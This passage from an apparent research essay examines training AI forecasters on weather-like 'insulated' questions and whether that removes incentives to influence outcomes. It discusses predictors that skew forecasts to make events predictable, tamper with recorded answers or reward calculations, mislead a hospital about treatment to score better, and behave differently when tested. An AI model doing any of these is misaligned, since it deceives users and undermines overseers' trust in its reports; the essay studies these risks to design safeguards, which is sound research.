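Chandak and colleagues' solution was to add 2,000 Metaculus questions to the final training set, less than 4% of the total. They found it important to keep these in separate batches. A small number of questions in the right format may therefore be enough to teach the format. It doesn't follow that a small number of political questions would be enough to teach politics, where there is much more to learn. Most insulated questions are naturally yes-or-no questions about a threshold, so a developer who uses them should at least vary the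 format.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the OpenForecaster method to a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with mixed results. Its Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. On FutureX, a benchmark of questions about upcoming events, training improved the score from 0.612 to 0.583. On Forecast-Dojo, a set of Polymarket questions with several possible answers, the score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. The model had trained on articles chosen in advance, but in the test it had to search for its own. After training, it made 8.3 calls to its research tools per question, down from 12.4.

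This evidence of failed transfer is suggestive but not strong. The confidence intervals for the two Forecast-Dojo scores overlap. The trained model gave a probability only for its preferred answer, and Ye and colleagues split the rest equally among the other candidates. If the model gave 40% to one of eight candidates, each of the other seven received about 8.6%, even if only one of them had a real chance. This equal split would worsen the score even if the model's judgement had not changed.

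### What can a model learn from random outcomes?

Many insulated questions have outcomes that are close to random given the available evidence. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how this affects training. Levy took arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren, kept those with answers from 25 to 75, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them in three ways. The first rewarded the model for how close its answer was to the correct one. The second treated the correct answer as a percentage probability, drew a random outcome from it, and rewarded the model for how close its answer was to that outcome. For example, a problem with the answer 60 had an outcome of 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. The third rewarded the model only for writing its answer in the correct format.

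The second method resembles forecasting, where the true probability is unknown and the reward depends on a single outcome. The third shows what the model achieves with no useful feedback about its answers. In one run, training on random outcomes worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers. In another run, which differed only in the random draws, it worked about as well as rewarding the format alone.

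Levy then repeated the experiment with more random draws and found that the favourable first run had been lucky. After 512 examples, models trained on random outcomes got about 65% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. Models rewarded only for the format, with no feedback on their answers, did slightly better at about 67.5%, and models trained on the correct answers got 75%.

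Training on random outcomes can correct a model's general overconfidence long before it teaches the model much about particular subjects. Suppose that true probabilities are around 0.5 and that all of a model's forecasts are 0.1 too high. Each outcome differs from its probability by about 0.5, so the average of 100 independent outcomes has a standard error of 0.05. An error of 0.1 is two standard errors, so about 100 questions are enough to detect it. But if the model makes 50 different errors of that size, each on a different kind of question, detecting them all takes about 5,000 questions. A general correction would not have helped in Levy's experiment, because the model had to solve each problem.

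Part of Levy's result may come from a flaw in the training algorithm. The version described earlier subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which distorts probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model's forecasts all lie close to r. Under the Brier score, a yes pushes the forecasts up in proportion to 1 − r, and a no pushes them down in proportion to r. The average pushes, 0.8(1 − r) and 0.2r, balance at r = 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push equally strong after either outcome. The forecasts then go up 80% of the time and down 20% of the time by similar amounts, so they drift towards certainty.

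Levy used the standard version, and in an October 2026 note regrets this and says it weakens the thesis's results on training from outcomes. Chandak and colleagues left the division out, as did Turtel and colleagues. Ye and colleagues tested both versions on Forecast-Dojo after the same amount of training, and the average Brier score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Part of the gap came from unusable answers, of which the model trained with the division gave 121 and the other gave 3. Ye and colleagues found that the division made forecasts more extreme but hardly affected which answer the model gave the highest probability. Training on highly random questions is therefore more promising than Levy's experiment suggests, but it still requires a large number of them.

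A developer can reduce the randomness by rewarding the model for matching a good probability instead of the outcome. Levy did this with market prices. On 512 Polymarket questions, the smallest model's average logarithmic penalty relative to the prices fell from 1.66 to 0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger but now old model, scored 0.62. When Levy instead trained models on the outcomes of questions from Metaculus and Manifold, they ended up answering 50% to everything. (The two experiments also gave the models different ways of finding information, so they are not a clean comparison.)

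For weather questions, the ensemble forecast can serve as this probability. If the true probability is 0.26, a single outcome, scored as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.44. If the ensemble's estimate is typically off by 0.05, its squared error is about 77 times smaller than the outcome's. In principle, one such estimate could carry as much information as about 77 outcomes. But the ensemble's errors may be systematic, in which case a model trained to match it would learn them, and more data would not average them out. Large earthquakes have no comparable source of probabilities.

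### Does training improve the search or the judgement?

Most users will let a forecasting model search for its own evidence, so it matters whether training improves the search, the use of what it finds, or only the final probability. Afifi and colleagues trained a model that searches for evidence and found that its calibration changed most. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It also fell in a version without web search or market prices, from 0.170 to 0.103, so the model didn't need better searches to become better calibrated.

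The trained model also made fewer search attempts, 2.25 per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues describe this as discipline, since the trained model repeated fewer searches after getting empty or blocked results. But each question allowed only three searches, so the untrained model often tried to search after using them up. Learning the limits of a particular set of tools is useful, but it is not a forecasting skill that would transfer elsewhere.

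The trained model was better calibrated, but its forecasts were still poor. Its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The market prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had excluded those where the market was nearly certain. A model can become much better calibrated on such questions without knowing enough to tell which events will happen.

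Ye and colleagues separated the search from the judgement more directly. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search and forecast on 1,028 Polymarket events, using several forecast dates for each. They then collected the articles that the trained and untrained models found for the test questions, and gave both sets to each model with its search tools turned off. The table shows the resulting Brier scores. Giving every possible answer the same probability would score 0.771.

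| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the scores by only 0.014 to 0.016. They also helped two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.011 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.012, so the search did improve slightly. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, roughly four times the gain from better articles.

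In the column without articles, the untrained model did worse than equal probabilities would have, which suggests that it was overconfident. Training improved its score by about 0.035, to about the level of equal probabilities. This gain looks mostly like learning to be less sure, which a model could plausibly learn from weather questions. If nothing but this caution transferred, a model trained on insulated questions might get roughly half of the total improvement of 0.074 (from 0.702 to 0.628). That is only a guess, because the parts may not simply add up, and caution learned from weather questions might not suit political ones.

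Weather questions could also teach a model to update its forecasts. Ye and colleagues found that training on several forecast dates per event gave a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for training on one date. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. A developer could use one temperature reading to score forecasts made ten, five and two days earlier, each based on the evidence available that day. This would teach the model how much to change its forecast as better weather evidence arrives, but not how to weigh other kinds of evidence, such as a minister's denial of a rumour.

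Neither Afifi and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report scores by subject. Ye and colleagues tested outside Forecast-Dojo only on FutureX, where their own training method improved the Brier score from 0.612 to 0.528. The gains were therefore not confined to one benchmark, but a model trained on current affairs could be expected to do better on other questions about current affairs. Mantic's gains on Metaculus questions have the same limitation.

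### Do the same forecasters lead on both kinds of question?

ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark, offers a different kind of evidence because it scores the same forecasters on two types of question. According to Epoch AI, market questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, while a program generates dataset questions from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. A few dataset questions are about temperatures at weather stations. Many of the others are not insulated, since forecasts can influence share prices. But they resemble insulated questions in form, because they are about the next value of a recorded series, whose past values provide a base rate.

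In spring 2026, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were ahead of every AI system on both dataset and market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Their Brier score on market questions was about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this comparison. On a preliminary leaderboard that includes only dataset questions, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median in March, but Good Judgment reports that three of them had fallen below it by April.

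By July, several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The strongest forecasters thus tend to do well on both market and dataset questions, though AI systems seem to have challenged the superforecasters earlier on dataset questions.

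Market scores are a poor measure of independent judgement, because forecasters see the market price when they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the scores of 527 forecasters as of 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Someone who knew nothing about politics could therefore get an excellent market score by copying the price.

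In a separate Metaculus comparison of people and AI systems, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI systems have thus improved rapidly on questions that people write for one another, as they have over the same period on questions generated from data.

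A larger model with better search tools will usually do better on both types of question, whatever its developer trained it on, so even a perfect correlation between the two rankings would not show that training on one type improves the other. Measuring transfer requires training a model on one type and checking whether its score on the other changes.

### Evidence from human forecasters

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good human calibration. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared Chicago forecasters' rain probabilities with what happened and found them very well calibrated. The forecasters had made thousands of similar forecasts, could soon check each one, and started from the output of numerical models. This shows that people can learn calibration on a subject their forecasts hardly influence, but not that they would also be calibrated about elections.

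In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether calibration training carries over to other tasks. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. They completed 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. After the training, participants did modestly better on several related tasks, but no better on two others. A three-session version gave similar results.

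This agrees fairly well with the results for language models. People would be expected to improve this quickly if they were mainly correcting one general error, such as overconfidence, since about 100 outcomes are enough to detect it. Transfer was also uneven in the work of Chandak and colleagues. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on factual questions, but the separate model trained only on free-form questions did not improve on yes-or-no ones. The comparison is tentative because the experiment involved few people, and language models and people may not learn calibration in the same way.

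People can also learn forecasting habits from explicit instruction. In the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave some participants about an hour of training on topics such as finding base rates and averaging estimates. Over four years, the trained participants' Brier scores on geopolitical questions were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained participants. So teaching people general principles directly can improve their forecasts of human affairs. An AI rewarded for its weather forecasts would have to learn the same principles without being told them.

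The psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments suggests the strengths and weaknesses of insulated questions. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt and accurate, so experience produces good judgement, while in a wicked one feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth's example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He gave them the disease himself by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so every case seemed to confirm his skill.

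The physician's predictions influenced their own outcomes, and insulated questions prevent this kind of misleading feedback. But Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer later added that an environment is kind only if people learn in the same situation in which they will use what they learned. Weather questions are a kind environment for learning to forecast the weather, but a partly wicked one for learning to forecast politics, even if the weather is measured accurately, because a forecaster trained on them never encounters a bluff or a broken promise.

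### An experiment on transfer

A direct test would train copies of one model on different sets of questions and compare them on the same test questions about politics and business. The test questions should all resolve after the last training question does, and the researchers should keep the forecasts private so they can't affect the outcomes. The comparison needs five versions of the model.

| Version | What it shows |
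|---|---|
| Untrained | The starting point |
| Untrained, with a simple correction to its probabilities | How much better calibration alone can achieve |
| Trained on insulated questions | Transfer from insulated questions |
| Trained on half insulated questions and half human affairs | Whether insulated questions can replace some of the others |
| Trained on human affairs | The benefit of practising on the right subjects |

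The three training sets should have equal effective sample sizes. If it takes ten weather questions, but only two political ones, to provide as much information as one independent question, then 5,000 effective questions would need 50,000 questions about the weather or 10,000 about politics. The researchers would estimate these ratios from the correlations between forecast errors. They should also give each model the same number of training updates, so each update would use more questions for the weather model. The sets should have similar yes rates and include both yes-or-no and free-form questions, or the experiment might measure familiarity with a base rate or a format.

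Transfer can be expressed as a share of the benefit from training on human affairs:

T = (B₀ − B_ins)/(B₀ − B_hum),

where B₀, B_ins and B_hum are the Brier scores of the untrained model, the one trained on insulated questions and the one trained on human affairs. Suppose these are 0.200, 0.188 and 0.170. Then T = 0.012/0.030, or 40%.

The simple correction helps researchers interpret such a result. They could fit it on a few hundred past questions about human affairs, for example by moving all of the untrained model's forecasts towards 50% by the amount that gives the best score. If the corrected model scored 0.190 on the test, it would already have a third of the benefit, and training on insulated questions would have added very little beyond what a formula with one adjustable number can provide. If the correction achieved almost nothing and the insulated training still gave 40%, the model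 would have learned something more, perhaps how to use base rates or weigh evidence.

The test set has to be fairly large. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 0.15, the difference between their scores on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 with 80% probability would take about 1,500 independent questions. Researchers should also train each version several times, since Levy's first two runs gave opposite results.

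An academic group could do the computing required. Chandak and colleagues' final training run took about 1,000 hours on H100 processors, and their whole project took about 20,000. Training three versions five times each at the scale of the final run would take about 15,000 hours.

The results would be more useful if researchers also reported them by type of question. Training on insulated questions is most likely to help where the main danger is overconfidence, such as in forecasting whether a long-delayed law will pass this month. It is least likely to help when the answer depends on whether a government is bluffing, or on the consequences of a decision that nobody has made yet. Repeating Ye and colleagues' exchange of articles could then show whether the model trained on insulated questions found worse evidence than the one trained on human affairs, or made worse forecasts from the same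 evidence.

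## Would such training remove the incentive to influence events?

A forecaster can improve a Brier score in two ways. If the forecast is r and the probability of a yes after publication is q, the expected score is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the error in the forecast, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. A forecaster can reduce the first by reporting more accurately, and the second by pushing q towards 0 or 1. On an insulated question, q is the same whatever the forecast, so only accuracy can improve the expected score. Training may still reinforce a lucky forecast, but it can't reinforce a forecast for changing the outcome.

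This argument is correct about rewards during training. It doesn't settle how the model will behave later, when people ask it about elections and bank runs.

### Questions that already have answers

Training on resolved questions, as Mantic did, also prevents forecasts from influencing the outcomes, and the questions can cover any subject. The one advantage of insulated questions is that a developer can publish forecasts while the outcomes are still pending and then train on the results, which avoids memorised answers and leaks from archives. For example, a forecasting service could send its users a temperature forecast each morning and train the model on that evening's reading. The advantage is narrow, though, because a developer can also train on pending political questions by keeping the forecasts secret until the questions resolve.

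Even when forecasts about politics are published, training doesn't always reward influence. In the training step described in the first section, the model gives four forecasts for one question, and the update depends on how their scores compare. Suppose the developer publishes one of the four at random and scores all four against the same outcome. If a higher published forecast makes a yes more likely, publishing 0.8 tends to favour the higher forecasts, and publishing 0.5 tends to favour the lower ones. When the probability of a yes changes linearly with the published forecast, these effects cancel on average, and training moves the forecasts towards a fixed point. But if the developer gets only one forecast per question and compares its score with the average for other questions, a forecast that makes its own event more predictable scores better, and training reinforces it.

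Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar contrast. Methods such as repeated gradient descent, which treat the outcome probability as fixed while they adjust the forecast, lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. In the bank-run example, a forecast would move towards 10% if it started below 60% and towards 90% if it started above 60%.

### How influence could appear after training

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if its developers never deliberately trained it on the effects of its predictions:

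- The model searches through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as economic competition.
- The model learns only from historical data, then generalises badly to a setting where its predictions matter.
- Developers build a powerful model by a method that doesn't rely on gradients.

Insulated questions protect well against favouring influence when selecting among models. *predictors as agents* notes that picking the best of many random parameter settings can favour influence even where gradient learning need not. Suppose a company runs many versions of a forecaster and keeps those with the best scores. If the true probability is 0.7 and the strength of influence is 0.2, exaggerating the forecast by the best amount improves the expected score by 0.0027. Scores on single questions have a standard deviation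 of about 0.18, so this advantage equals the standard error of one version's average score only after roughly 4,700 independent questions, or about 2 billion if the strength of influence is 0.01. The protection disappears if the company later selects versions by their scores on published political forecasts.

Generalisation is harder to rule out. Rubi and Johannes, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own predictions and "consequence-aware" if it accounts for them. On insulated questions, there are no such effects, so a consequence-aware model that maximises its score gives the same forecasts as a consequence-blind one. Both get the same rewards, so training can't favour either. Their forecasts differ only when influence is possible. With an influence of 0.2 and a true probability of 0.7, the blind model would forecast 0.70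 and the aware one about 0.77.

Resolved political questions can distinguish the two if the model doesn't realise that the answers are already fixed. The aware model would exaggerate to try to move the outcome, but it couldn't change it, and exaggerating would worsen its expected score by about 0.004. Training would therefore discourage exaggeration. In this respect, old political questions are better practice than new weather questions. But a capable model may recognise an old question, report 0.70, and exaggerate only when people will read its forecast.

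One argument is that a model trained without influence would not become consequence-aware at all. If developers train only on forecasts they didn't read before the questions resolved, training never reinforces a self-fulfilling forecast. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* quotes a stronger argument, that a learner trained on fixed answers has no incentive even to form the idea that its computations have effects elsewhere.

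The opposing argument is that a sufficiently capable model could work out for itself that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. This is plausible, and almost unavoidable for a political forecaster, which has to understand how polls and market prices affect voters. But understanding that forecasts have effects is different from choosing forecasts for their effects. The disagreement is about whether training would produce that behavior as well as the understanding, and insulated questions provide no evidence either way.

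The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that a trained predictor probably wouldn't have goals of its own, because predictors that do make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. This argument is less reassuring if the training method favours such predictors than if it picks an accurate predictor more or less at random. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn that optimising for downstream outcomes could introduce goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. They propose training a predictor to approximate Bayesian probabilities given a set of statements labelled with their context.

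Hudson's experiments provide some direct evidence, but only in a toy environment. A small neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the best predicted results. When Hudson deliberately let training take account of how the predictions affected this choice, the network learned to steer the decision maker towards actions whose results were easy to predict. Its predictions became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all eight, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

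Hudson then took networks that had learned to steer and removed the effect of their predictions from training, which is comparable to training them only on historical data. The steering decreased, but faster and further when Hudson made two slightly different predictions compete. Pretraining on historical data made no major difference, which suggests that training without influence doesn't protect a model if later training rewards influence. These networks could not reason about their situation, so the experiments can't show whether a capable model would discover influence on its own.

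Insulation also applies only to the answer to each question, not to which questions come next. A model rewarded for its total score over many questions could gain from forecasts that lead its developers to ask easier ones. Rubi and Johannes think a safe predictor probably has to treat each forecast in isolation.

### Influence on the record

Insulating an event doesn't protect its record, as the suspected tampering in Paris suggests. For an agent that can run programs or send messages as well as forecast, the recorded answer has to be insulated from all its actions:

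P(Y | do(A = a)) = P(Y) for every action a that its tools allow.

The reward for changing a record can be much larger than the reward for exaggerating. If an event has a probability of 0.3, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster that could determine the recorded answer would score 0. That improvement is about eighty times the improvement from the best exaggeration with an influence of 0.2. Even a few chance rewards for such an action during training could therefore reinforce it strongly.

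In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published Arun's proposal *Recursive forecasting*, which distinguishes two versions of the problem. In measurement tampering, an AI interferes with the observations that determine its reward, like a thief who puts a picture of the stolen diamond in front of the security camera. In reward signal capture, an AI controls the calculation of the reward itself. Choosing questions about the weather does nothing to prevent reward signal capture. To prevent both, a developer has to keep the model's tools away from the records and the scoring program. This is easier with resolved questions, because the developer can store the answers before training starts.

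### Influence without an incentive

A model with no incentive to influence an election can still influence it once its forecast is published. Voters react to the number according to how much they trust the model, whatever questions its developers used for training. Arun gives an example in which several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The model forecasts that most will speed up, so each company decides that waiting is too risky, and they all speed up. The forecast could have this effect even if it was the model's honest best estimate.

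Some influence is also desirable. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask a model to identify future risks want its predictions to prevent those risks. A flood warning succeeds if people leave before the water arrives, even though their leaving makes a forecast of many deaths wrong.

Removing the incentive matters for accuracy because the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. Suppose the forecast is at a fixed point, so r = q. In the formula at the start of this section, changing the forecast by a small amount d adds an error of order d² to the first term but changes the second term by an amount roughly proportional to d. A small enough exaggeration or understatement therefore improves the score, unless q is exactly one half or doesn't respond to the forecast.

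Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen how the forecast influenced their probabilities. The average straight-line distance between the five reported probabilities and the five resulting ones was 0.10. The influence in these simulations was strong, so the figure is not an estimate for real questions.

Changing the scoring rule offers limited help. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rule can make the misreporting arbitrarily small, but it rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. If the outcome probability can change as much as the forecast does, and the permitted error is 0.01, their rule makes accuracy near a probability of 2/3 about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

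### Rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove the incentive on questions that forecasts can influence. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. The paper's "counterfactual oracle" gives a forecast before it is decided whether anyone will see it. Chance then determines which of two procedures follows.

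With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and nobody ever reads the forecast. An automated system waits for the outcome, scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle that score as its reward. In all other cases, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the forecast. The reward is therefore

R = I × S,

where S is the score and I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. Forecasts that people read earn nothing, whatever their effects. The oracle maximises its expected reward by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. This holds even for an oracle that fully understands its influence and searches for the forecast with the best expected reward, which is a stronger protection than insulated questions can give.

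Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company's profit became 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for read ones. Once it had learned the unread profits, its forecasts would have been 23% too low when people read them, because each actual profit was 1.3 times the forecast.

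The method also needs many questions. *FutureWorld* had 322 usable questions a day. If a developer with that many hid 1% of its forecasts, about three a day would provide a reward, and collecting 1,000 would take most of a year. Hiding a larger share would speed up training but give users fewer forecasts.

Secrecy can fail if users ask the same question again, because they may read and react to another forecast on it. Other forecasters cause a similar problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both predict semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but learns how people respond to the other's. In the fictional company example, suppose each oracle's forecast would have the same effect on profit if published alone. The two forecasts would agree when r = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6r, which gives r = 10.5, although the company would have earned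 6 without any forecasts.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each way that people might respond. Hudson illustrates the problem with a single forecast using a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is self-consistent, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care.

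A conditional forecast would give both numbers, 90% and 20%, so the hospital could see that the care works. But the model would have an incentive to mislead the hospital about the care. If it reports honestly, the hospital treats the patient, and the expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds the care and so never discovers that the claim is false, and the expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

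Hudson proposes using two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains. If one predictor falsely claims that the care is harmful, the other can honestly forecast 20%. A hospital that acts on the more favourable forecast for each option will then provide the care, and the first predictor will lose. Hudson's proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, although competition also worked in the toy experiments when their predictions differed slightly.

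Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the forecaster only for the match between the forecast, r, and the resulting probability, q. For the Brier score, this means dropping q(1 − q) and keeping (r − q)². Nobody observes q directly, but if two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ followed the same forecast, the product (r − y₁)(r − y₂) would equal (r − q)² on average. This could work for a treatment given to many similar patients, but not for an election, which happens only once.

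The table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | What it blocks | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated questions only | Reward for influencing events, even when forecasts are public | Unknown behaviour on other questions, and possible influence on records | Nearly all questions about individual decisions |
| Resolved questions | Reward for influencing events, on any subject | Unknown behaviour if the model recognises old questions | Checks for memorised and leaked answers |
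| Rewarding only unread forecasts | Reward for influence, even on questions where published forecasts have it | Leaks through repeated questions and other forecasters | Most forecasts provide no training, and published ones ignore their own effects |
| Forecasts conditional on the response | Influence that acts through the response | An incentive to steer the response, unless predictors compete | A forecast for every option, most of which nobody tests |

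For a general forecaster, resolved questions are the better starting point, because they remove the same reward during training and limit coverage much less. Resolved questions need some care once a model has been in use for a while, since its forecasts may have influenced the outcomes in its next training set. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes research in which over-reliance on a model's predictions led to more false positives when the model later trained on cases it had predicted. Insulated questions are most useful for training on forecasts the public is already reading.

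### Long-range questions

Insulated questions may also suit recursive forecasting, Arun's method for getting long-range forecasts from a model that optimizes only for rewards it will receive soon. Suppose a developer wants an August forecast of a November election. In August, the model predicts its September answer. In September, it predicts its October answer, and in October it predicts the election result. Each answer earns a reward for matching the next one, and the last earns a reward for matching the result. If the model predicts that its later answers will be honest, its best strategy in August is to give its honest estimate of the election result.

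Arun recommends the method for cases in which the forecast does not substantially affect the resolution. A published election forecast could sway voters, and the problem gets harder if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts. September's Arctic sea ice would be a safer subject. Even then, only the last step has an answer the model can hardly influence, because in the earlier steps it predicts its own forecasts. If the model sees its June forecast when it answers in July, it may repeat the number to make the June forecast look accurate. A developer could reduce this risk by hiding earlier forecasts from the model.

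### A test in simulation

Researchers could test whether training on insulated questions changes how a model behaves when its forecasts can influence events. They would train three copies of the same model: one on insulated questions, one on resolved questions about all subjects, and one on a mixture of subjects with rewards only for forecasts that nobody read. They would compare these with a copy given no forecasting training and a copy rewarded for published forecasts that influenced their outcomes.

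Each copy would then forecast events in a simulated world where forecasts affect outcomes. The researchers would give it evidence that supports a known probability p and describe how strongly people react to forecasts. A program would draw the outcome using the drift formula from the first section. In that formula, p is both the probability without a forecast and the only fixed point (unless the influence is total), so an honest forecaster would report p whether or not it accounted for its influence.

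The researchers would ask each question with three strengths of influence. If p is 0.7, a model that fully exploits its influence would report about 0.67 when the influence is −0.2, 0.70 when it is zero and 0.77 when it is 0.2. An honest model would report 0.70 each time. An overconfident model might report 0.77 each time, so the researchers should measure how much each model's forecasts change with the influence. Dividing the change in the forecast as the influence rises from zero to 0.2 by 0.067, the change expected from full exploitation, gives a score of 0 for an honest model and 1 for one that fully exploits its influence.

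If a model's repeated forecasts for the same question have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 900 pairs of questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a score of 0.2. The researchers could run this part without rewarding the models, to see how the earlier training generalises. They could then start rewarding accuracy in the simulated world and measure how quickly each copy learns to exaggerate. If the copy trained on insulated questions learned as quickly as the untrained one, its earlier training would have given it no resistance.

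The simulation should also include the bank run with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A model that starts near 60% but consistently moves to 10% or 90% may be choosing the more predictable outcome, even though its forecasts are accurate. The researchers would have to disguise the test, because a model that recognises it might behave differently during the test than when real people read its forecasts. They should repeat the test on more capable models, since a small model might report honestly only because it can't work out how to exploit its influence.
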